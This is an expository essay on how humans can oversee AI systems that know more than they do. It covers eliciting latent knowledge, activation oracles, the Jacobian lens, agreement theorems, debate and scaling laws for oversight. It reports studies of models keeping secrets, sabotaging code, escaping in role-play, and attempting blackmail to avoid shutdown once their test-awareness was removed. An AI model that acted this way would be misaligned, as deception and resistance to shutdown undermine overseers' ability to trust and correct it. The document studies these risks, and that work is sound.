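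A control group could separate these explanations. Its members would take the same tests, but between them they would study AlphaZero's best lines in positions unrelated to the concepts. If they improved just as much, the concepts made no difference. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison for the student network, which learned much more from positions that showed the concept than from random ones. They don't describe a similar comparison for the grandmasters.

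The scoring could also have missed some learning. A move counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes before choosing another. The preprint suggests that these players may have learned the idea but trusted their old habits more. An overseer could likewise understand a system's warning and still approve the plan that looks normal.

If the improvement does come from the concepts, it is a case of integration without words. The researchers did attempt some bridging for their readers by describing one concept as roughly a matter of manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, though they warn that any such label oversimplifies. A player who had read only that description would probably not have found many of the moves.

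### Ten years of stronger opponents

Go players have had longer to learn from superhuman programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that people played better after such programs appeared. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks at how the style of professional games changed between 1980 and 2026.

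They measured what they call strategic tension, meaning how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo, a Go program, to predict who would end up owning each point, then placed a stone at random and recorded the groups and areas whose predictions changed together. Repeating this gives a network of connections, and its tension is high when one move can affect many places at once. Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled above its old level.

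The rise in tension began years before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo cannot have started it, though weaker Go programs were already improving by then. Random moves produce more tension than good ones for most of the game, so high tension does not by itself show skill. Professionals still make more mistakes as complicated fights build up, while the strongest programs seem to make few throughout. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to play more complex positions but still handle them less well than programs do.

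Most Go players don't learn directly from the programs' calculations. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) examines a decade of Korean Go commentary, in which experts name, translate, soften or resist the programs' evaluations for their audience. Specialists could do the same for a regulator, though a softened warning might be worse than no warning at all.

Learning from one source has risks too. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier work linking AI in board games to better and more original moves, but also to players converging on fewer patterns. If every expert learns from the same program, they may all share its blind spots. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by exploiting a weakness that most beginners would have noticed. He had learned how from another program, which researchers had trained to find such weaknesses. Overseers could likewise learn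 some of their most useful concepts from a system built to find weaknesses in the one they oversee.

### Whether teaching can keep pace

Teaching people one concept at a time will not close the total knowledge gap if the system learns faster than they do. But people can learn more concepts than the chess study might suggest. In 2016 Brysbaert and colleagues estimated that a typical 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 dictionary words, or nearly six for every day of her life. However, most of those words are easier to learn than AlphaZero's ideas, and the people around her already knew the words.

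People can also divide up the work. If a system comes up with ten important new concepts a day, and a specialist needs a week to learn one, 70 specialists could keep up. They could then teach their colleagues, which should be easier than extracting the concepts from the network. This would fail when a decision depended on several concepts and nobody knew more than one of them.

New words are more useful when people can combine them. A hundred new adjectives form 4,950 pairs, and people don't have to learn each pair separately. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with three new words, one each for answers that were short, contained more numbers, or were more probable according to Gemini. When they asked Gemma for all three qualities at once, using the new words scored 0.48 out of 1 on a combined measure, compared with 0.39 for using five examples. Gemma was worse at combinations than at single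 concepts, so a large vocabulary may be less useful in practice than we would expect from the number of pairs.

A machine's vocabulary can also go out of date. A new word's embedding is trained for one frozen model, so if the company retrains the model, someone may have to train the word again and check that it still does the same thing. English descriptions may last longer, since "lack" worked on two different models. AlphaZero had finished learning before the grandmasters' lessons began. If it had kept learning, it might have replaced an idea with a better one by the time the grandmasters mastered it.

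The bigger difficulty is knowing which concepts to learn. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so their results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. A chess player can ignore the other concepts and still improve, but an overseer can't safely ignore them, because the filter might remove the concept behind a dangerous decision.

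She could use the researchers' method of starting from disagreements. Suppose a new version of the water system makes the same choice as the old one, which she has learned to trust, on 9,990 of the last 10,000 valve changes. She could start by learning what explains the other ten. This would take her days rather than years, but it would not reveal a danger that both versions had missed.

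## Checking that an AI's report says what it knows

The engineer could ask the system about such dangers. If it has learned that a valve change will let sewage into the mains, she needs only a truthful answer to "Will this make people ill?" But she can't tell a truthful answer from one that merely sounds right. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train a system to report what it knows, including facts that people can't see for themselves.

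### The guarded diamond

In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond, using a camera and many locks and other devices. The system relies on a *predictor*, a network that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

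Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. Eventually the search may find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake so good that the video shows nothing wrong. But to predict that video, the predictor probably had to work out that a fake would replace the diamond, and in that sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a clever enough plan might fool every camera, and the owners would be in an arms race with their own security system. They therefore add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions whose answers people are sure of, in the hope that it also answers harder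 ones correctly.

The reporter could learn to do this in two ways. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's calculations represents the diamond's location and puts that into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
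|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and the thief gives up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes a photograph over the lens, but its edge shows | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Glare hides the diamond and people think it has gone | No | Yes | No |

People can confidently label cases like the first three, but training on a million more of them would not separate the two reporters. The simulator gives the answer a person would give, which is also the label. If the translator gives the same answer in every training case, both reporters get a perfect score. Which one the training produces then depends on something other than the labels, such as which is simpler.

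Labelling the harder cases in the same way would make things worse. A person would label the perfect fake "Yes", so training would count the translator's correct answer as an error. If k labels are wrong, the translator is scored as making k errors and the simulator as making none.

### Better-informed teachers

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where it would fail. They reject a method after one plausible failure, because they want one that works however the predictor computes its predictions. The method must also need only slightly more computing power than training the system without it.

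The builder might get labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that copied the observers would be penalized in training. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would match every label in training and still miss a plan that relied on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

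AI assistants could teach people such facts, perhaps with the help of debates between AI systems. Even if the assistants were honest, this might take too many resources. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The reporter could then learn to simulate the best-informed person that the available resources could produce, who would still know less than the predictor.

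The builder's most ambitious idea is to search for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have them adopt it. They would then know what the predictor knows without having to discover it step by step. The breaker replies that the best picture for predicting videos may not include the concept of a diamond. Somebody who adopted it could predict every frame and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

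### When nothing in the system matches "diamond"

Some mismatches between concepts are easy to deal with. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the reporter can search the points inside the room for a diamond. If the predictor tracks atoms, the search is more complicated, but the record still contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a predictor whose calculations don't resemble anything people would call a concept. The theorem about natural latents would guarantee a match for "diamond" only if its assumptions held, and it would not provide a way to find the match.

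One way to decide what a faithful answer would be is to ask why things look the way they do. Imagine a system that represents the world as constantly changing fields, in which no object stays the same from one minute to the next. If someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, it should say yes if the chair has simply stood there, but not if somebody has replaced it with a copy. People use "the same chair" to explain why the chair looks as it did before, and that explanation is wrong if the chair was replaced.

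Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to words for things that don't exist. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI system knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the system should probably say that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, it should say that there was none. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy in such cases, and they would not reject a training method for getting one wrong.

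The predictor may also compute nothing that depends on whether the diamond is there. According to the report, one informal sign that a system knows a fact is that some feature of its calculations reliably tracks the fact and improves its predictions. A predictor that produces the same video in the same way for a diamond and a fake shows no such sign. Its faithful answer would then be "I don't know", and no method of questioning could reveal more.

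The report deals only with questions that people already understand, and accepts that important things may happen that nobody knows how to ask about. It suggests this could still be enough for safety, because people don't need new concepts to ask whether they are alive and healthy, and a system that kept them alive and healthy would give them time to learn what they don't yet understand.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

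If labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps the training could penalise the simulator for the way it works. The report considers several penalties:

| What to penalise | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a model of how people think | Translating a huge predictor could be more complicated than modelling a person |
| Long calculations | The translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Reasoning as a person would may be quick in the training cases |
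| Relying on the predictor's last steps | The simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe is sometimes clear earlier |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, as a dictionary fits one language | A simulator could check for that predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
| Answers that look inconsistent across cases | The simulator reports tampering only when people could detect it | It could learn to make its answers look consistent |

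The third penalty can fail if a thief first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and only later decides whether to take it. Once he has rigged the camera, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early could say "Yes" at that point.

These failures are hypothetical, and nobody measured how often they would happen. Christiano still put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

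### What a theorem from 2026 rules out

EleutherAI also took up the problem in a project described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models. Nearly five years after the original report, Friedl, Ward and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved and proved a limit on what training can achieve in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

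Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they can't check one about sunshine, even though the system may be able to infer it from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method relies on feedback and considers only the system's behaviour, it can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. It may instead produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would approve.

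The theorem supports what Christiano and colleagues already suspected when they moved from better labels to penalties on how the reporter works. It is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not rule out a method that produces an honest system 99 times in 100, or one that examines the network's internal calculations.

Facts that people can't observe today may also become observable. In 1846, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Johann Galle then saw the planet through a telescope and corrected its position by a degree. The weather developers could buy a sunshine recorder and check the system's past answers. But if they used the recorder to train a new system, the new system might learn to simulate people who own a recorder.

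### Training one model to read another

As a network processes text, it produces lists of numbers called *activations*, which carry what it has worked out so far. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about these numbers. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers add the original model's activations to the copy's own at the positions of placeholder words, then ask the copy a question in plain English.

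They trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the first model was following, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the ones that had produced the activations. For a model with eight billion weights, training took only ten hours on one advanced chip.

The researchers tested the oracles on models with known secrets. Twenty of these models played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method of looking inside the model. In another test, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, the oracle did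 worse than the best method that didn't look inside the model, which was to start a sentence such as "The secret is..." and let the model finish it.

In another test, an oracle missed most of the facts that models could give when questioned directly. The researchers taught three open models facts about 100 invented people, including their favourite foods and sports, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The models got over 80% right when asked open-ended questions. Some of the facts may not have been in those activations, since a simpler detector found only 25% in earlier work on similar data. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did better, at 35%.

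None of these scores measures how much of the information in an activation the answers leave out. An oracle may correctly name a person's favourite food, but the same activation may encode many other facts that nobody asked about.

Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles also guess, often answering with little basis, because their training hadn't taught them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's omissions are also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle doesn't mention sewage, the system may not expect any, or the oracle may be unable to report it.

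Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on activations from a single layer, halfway through the model. The newer oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer of a model with 27 billion weights. This gives it more information, but its reports still include only some of it.

### Words a model is ready to say

A different method needs no second model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a tiny change to the activations at each layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that word and later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table J for each layer. If h is the activation at that layer and W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final layer into scores for words, then

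W × J × h

scores every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, apart from a rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. The researchers call this the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions, swaps like this changed the model's top answer to the one that fitted the new concept 70% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible words, because the researchers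 used the list to predict what the model would do.

They also tested whether a model could report its own state. They told it that somebody might have implanted a thought in it, and they began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. With nothing implanted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". This answer wasn't arbitrary, since the lens had already shown that word while the model was reading. When the researchers added the pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it reported lightning, and it named the added concept in most trials. This shows that the model can often name an implanted thought. It doesn't show that the model can detect whether one has been implanted, because the researchers supplied the claim that there was a thought.

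### The other nine-tenths

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at every layer they examined. They also split the patterns for individual concepts into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The expressible part typically made up 6–7% of a pattern but had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, the model picked something, such as a sport, and then named it. When the researchers replaced the expressible part of the sport's pattern with that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

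Much of the remaining 90% seems to deal with grammar and other routine matters, so it does not follow that the lens misses 90% of what the model knows. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this routine processing to the circuits that adjust your posture while you read. But some of what a model does without the expressible part would matter to an overseer. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Results were similar for eight passages. An overseer who relied on the model's report would have been wrong about which language it would write in.

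The researchers forced that disagreement, so it doesn't show how often models misreport their states on their own. In a more encouraging experiment, a model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When someone asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model usually gave the right answer. So asking a question can bring some knowledge into a form the model can report.

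The lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the patterns for those and related words. Its suspicion that the situation was a test had been one reason it behaved well.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim the lens is enough to monitor a model. A well-practised form of bad behaviour might not involve the expressible part at all, and a concept without a one-word name may not show up clearly. Some of the word lists make no sense to the researchers. Even a clear list doesn't show how its words fit together. An engineer who saw "valve" and "poison" could not tell whether the valve would let the poison in or keep it out. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although outsiders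 can try the lens on open ones, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example.

### Marking answers that nobody knows

Karvonen and colleagues could score their oracle at 21% only because they knew the secret words. The researchers who added "lightning" to a model's activations likewise knew what it should report. Planted facts are a good test of whether a method reads anything from a model, since the oracle could not have found the secret words in the text. But an overseer most needs help with facts that were not planted and that no human knows.

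A good score on the first kind of fact doesn't guarantee a good score on the second. These tests resemble the vault case, where the operator knows something the observers don't, and the breaker's objection still applies. People supplied the answers to many of the oracle's training questions, including whether statements were true, so the oracle might have learned to recognise what well-informed people would call true. It would then score just as well on planted secrets that such people could work out. Training the oracle to predict the surrounding words needs no human labels, but it only rewards the oracle for getting visible text right.

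Some checks don't require anyone to know the correct answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the two options reversed. If the answer changes with the order, it reveals little about the model. Researchers can also ask an oracle the same question several times and keep its answer only if most of the responses agree. Both checks catch inconsistent answers, but a human simulator could pass them by giving the same wrong answer each time.

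*Natural-language autoencoders* offers a way to measure how much a description leaves out. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version shows how much was lost, even if nobody knows what the activation means. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that people would understand the description, because the two networks might give words meanings that only they share, much as Gemma used "lack" for short answers.

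The engineer could also test an oracle's answer by changing the system. Suppose the oracle says that the system is keeping a valve shut because it expects sewage. In a simulation, she could remove the pattern that the oracle calls "sewage" and see whether the system opens the valve. If it does, the pattern probably affects the decision. She would have to test some water to find out whether the pattern stands for sewage.

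## Overseeing a system without sharing all it knows

When the engineer tests the water, she finds out whether the system was right about the sewage without learning how it knew. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument, that overseers need a system's knowledge to judge its conduct, is therefore too strong. It may still hold for the decisions that matter most, since she can't always run a test first. Without the system's knowledge, she needs either a reason to trust its answers or a way to catch false ones.

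### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob start with the same *prior*, the probabilities they give to everything before they see any evidence, and then see different evidence. If both reason perfectly and each knows the other's estimate of some probability (and knows that the other knows, and so on), their estimates must be equal, even if neither knows what sort of evidence the other has.

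Aumann's theorem left open how long they would have to talk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, answered this in 2005. He had suspected that the conversation might be absurdly long, since two people who know different things might have to tell each other most of them. Instead, he found that they can simply take turns announcing their current estimates of the quantity in question, such as the chance that a valve change will contaminate the mains. Each revises her own estimate after hearing the other's. They will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

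1/(δε²)

messages. The amount that either of them knows does not appear in the formula.

If ε and δ are both 0.1, then 1/(δε²) is 1,000, so they need at most 1,000 messages to have a 90% chance of agreeing to within ten percentage points. This is because, as long as they are still too likely to disagree, each message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε², or 0.001. The estimates are between 0 and 1, so their average square can't exceed 1, and this can't happen more than 1,000 times.

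An exact estimate may have endless decimal places, so Aaronson also considered two-bit messages. Each rates the speaker's estimate as "high", "medium" or "low" relative to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), but the proof multiplies it by 3,072, giving about three million messages. Aaronson didn't try to reduce that factor. At 10 bits a second, the engineer and her system would need at most 21 eight-hour days, compared with the 500 to 1,000 careers it would take to hear everything in a trillion-weight network. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the result and calls it "profound and compelling".

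The conversation would be very unlike a human one. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, whereas people in her position usually hope to move the other person only a little. If an AI system already knows everything the engineer knows, one message is enough, because she should adopt whatever number it gives her, but she would then be trusting the system without checking anything.

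### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs conditions that an overseer may not have:

- Both sides are honest. If the system believes that the danger is 90% and announces 1%, the engineer will end up agreeing that the danger is small.
- They share a prior. This includes agreeing in advance about what every piece of evidence, and every ambiguous sentence, would indicate. Each must also know what the other would have learned in any possible situation.
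- Both can state the question, which rules out any danger that the engineer has no way to describe.
- Both reason perfectly, or well enough to pass for perfect reasoners. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can manage this, but the time his method takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ at 0.1, that expression is a billion. He accepts that the method isn't practical.

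Even when all four conditions hold, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two people who both ignored their evidence and answered "50%" would agree before exchanging any messages. If two people share a prior that is badly wrong about the world, they may agree on a badly wrong answer, or agree less often than they expected.

Honesty is the most important of these conditions for the pessimistic argument. The theorem shows that a huge difference in knowledge doesn't by itself make agreement hard to reach, but an overseer who could already rely on the system to be honest and to share her prior would have little left to worry about.

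### More objectives and more people

One estimate of one quantity is also a small part of what people want from an AI system. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, who must agree on M objectives. He argues that in some cases any method needs on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. With two agents, one objective and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is only 3.3 bits. For ten agents and 1,000 objectives, adding up 3.3 bits for each of the 45 pairs on each objective gives about 150,000 bits, or some four hours at 10 bits a second. The cost becomes hopeless when somebody tries to settle every human value separately, and Nayebi concludes that people have to agree on a shorter list of priorities.

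The growth with M is easy to accept, since the answers to unrelated questions have to be communicated separately, but the N² growth is more doubtful. The proof adds up the communication each pair of agents needs, as if every pair had to hold its own conversation. But the agents in its example only have to agree on a sum. They could each send their number to one clerk, who would tell everyone the total, and the total communication would then grow only slightly faster than N.

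Nayebi's other result bears more directly on the knowledge gap. He drops the assumption of a common prior and shows that two agents can still agree on one objective, but his method may need up to the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world, D is about 10⁹⁰. Agents with different priors may not need that many messages, because D appears only in the upper bound and not in the lower bound. But Aaronson's formula has no such term, so his theorem is no longer reassuring when the system and its overseer begin with different views of the world.

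The paper also advises overseers to concentrate on safety-critical cases instead of spreading their checks evenly. With a limited number of checks and a huge number of possible situations, an even spread will usually miss the rare disasters. The engineer in effect follows this advice if she asks only about the relevant gap.

### Checking someone you don't trust

Computer scientists have found ways to check claims without relying on the honesty of whoever makes them. In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. The verifier chooses some questions at random, so the prover can't prepare consistent false answers.

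Suppose the system claims that gloobish water differs from ordinary water, and the engineer can't detect any difference. She fills two identical bottles, one with each. Out of the system's sight, she tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then asks it which is which. If there is no difference, the system can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be nearly certain that gloobishness is real, though she still won't know what it is or whether it hurts anyone.

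The method can do much more with mathematical claims. Suppose a town has 40 valves, each open or shut, and the system claims that none of the 2⁴⁰ possible settings, about a trillion, lets sewage into the mains. An engineer with a diagram of the pipes can turn this into algebra with a polynomial g(x₁, ..., x₄₀) that equals 1 for a dangerous setting and 0 for a safe one. The system's claim is then that the values of g over all the settings add up to 0. She can check it as follows, doing all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a 21-digit prime number:

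1. She asks for the sum over the other 39 valves as a polynomial s₁(x), where x stands for the first valve.
2. She checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0, as the system's claim requires.
3. She picks a random number r₁ and puts it in place of the first valve. The system must now defend the claim that the sum over the other 39 valves is s₁(r₁).
4. They repeat this for each valve. At the end she works out g(r₁, ..., r₄₀) for herself and compares it with the system's last answer.

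If the original claim was false, the system has to give a false polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less have the same value at no more than ten points, so a random number almost always leaves the system with another false claim to prove. If no valve appears in g to a power higher than 10, the engineer's laptop can do 40 short checks, one per round, instead of a trillion long ones, and the chance that a false claim passes them all is below one in 10¹⁷.

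In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to show that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer took. But the theorem puts no limit on the prover's computing power, and with 300 valves even an honest system might be unable to calculate the sums it had to report. The procedure also checks only claims about g, so its results are only as reliable as the diagram.

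### Debate

Most claims that overseers care about aren't about polynomials. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that works in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

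A judge can settle a large dispute this way by looking at a small part of it. Suppose one system says that a million invoices add up to a certain total, and another says the total is wrong. The first must state a total for each half of the invoices, and the second picks the half it disputes. After twenty rounds of halving, one invoice is left, and the judge reads it. If the first system lied about the total, it had to lie about at least one half in each round, so an opponent that knew the invoices could trace the lie to a single false figure. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power could settle the same very large class of problems as in Shamir's theorem.

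Real debaters can fall short of perfect play, because a debater may know that a claim is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. For example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime even when nobody can find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the range where the smallest one would have to lie, and none in the upper half either. One of those statements is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she has to choose a half at each step, she'll almost certainly choose wrongly at some point, and the judge will find no mistake at the end. In this case the judge could run the quick test himself, but many other false claims have no such test.

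Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this problem in their 2025 paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, still divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only estimates how probable each part is. The prover must then choose a part and argue that the estimate for it is too high or too low. For the number above, the estimator can give each half a probability of 50%. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't show that either estimate is wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

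The protocol's main assumption is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be right. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the argument has a 37% chance of being sound. If each is 99.99% likely, the chance is 90%. An estimator that can't tell 99.9% from 99.99% can't judge the argument, so the protocol's guarantee doesn't cover it. Arguments like this are common in mathematics and engineering, so the guarantee leaves out a good deal.

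### Judges who haven't read the story

Several experiments have tested judges who lack information that the debaters have. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a simple program, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The judge was right 59% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 89% of the time when it saw six pixels from a debate.

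Later studies used questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Michael and colleagues, whose work on consultancy found advisers obscuring the evidence, also tested debates between people. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 2024 Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with only the question. For judges that were weaker models, the figures were 76% and 48%. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that weaker models answered more accurately after a debate than alone when the debaters had a text the weaker models couldn't see. The results were mixed when both had the same information.

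These results support the view that an overseer can manage without sharing a system's knowledge. But in the story experiments, debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. Nobody can check what a network has learned about water pressure that way. The right answers were also known, so the researchers could tell when judges were wrong.

A debater trained on judges' verdicts learns to say what judges find convincing, which isn't always true. If both debaters make the same mistake, or if cooperating is easier for them than competing, the judge may hear no objection.

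### Overseers that fall behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They gave each model separate scores for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

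1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They then compared these scores with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A model rated 400 points above another should win about ten of every eleven votes between them.

People could oversee a much stronger Houdini through a chain of models instead of a single Guard. A model they trust oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated the chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer.

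| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A debate judge would score 50% by tossing a coin, so the debate result is weaker than it looks next to the others. The trends are more encouraging than the overall scores. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, more capable saboteurs won more often because more of their sabotage worked, not because they hid it better.

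Engels and colleagues made the estimates from lines fitted to the scores of single games, without playing out the chains. Every Guard was a language model, and every Houdini had been told to misbehave. Much of the sabotage would have been obvious to a human programmer. The estimates also concern a gap in general capability, not in knowledge.

Even a good overseer has to keep succeeding. If each round of oversight carries a 1% chance of permanently losing control, and there are four rounds a year, the overseer is more likely than not to lose control within about 17 years.

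### Hundreds of proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics recently provided a much larger test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Experts often need months to check a major proof, so a release this large presents facts that would change an overseer's verdict far faster than people can absorb them.

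A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have that difficulty. It can check a proof without understanding what the proof is about, and the people who rely on it don't have to understand the proof either. Mathematicians had already used proof checkers on human work. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls, and said only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues removed the remaining doubt with a computer-checked proof in 2014.

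But only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI reworked another 14 papers and found the problems in its own audit.

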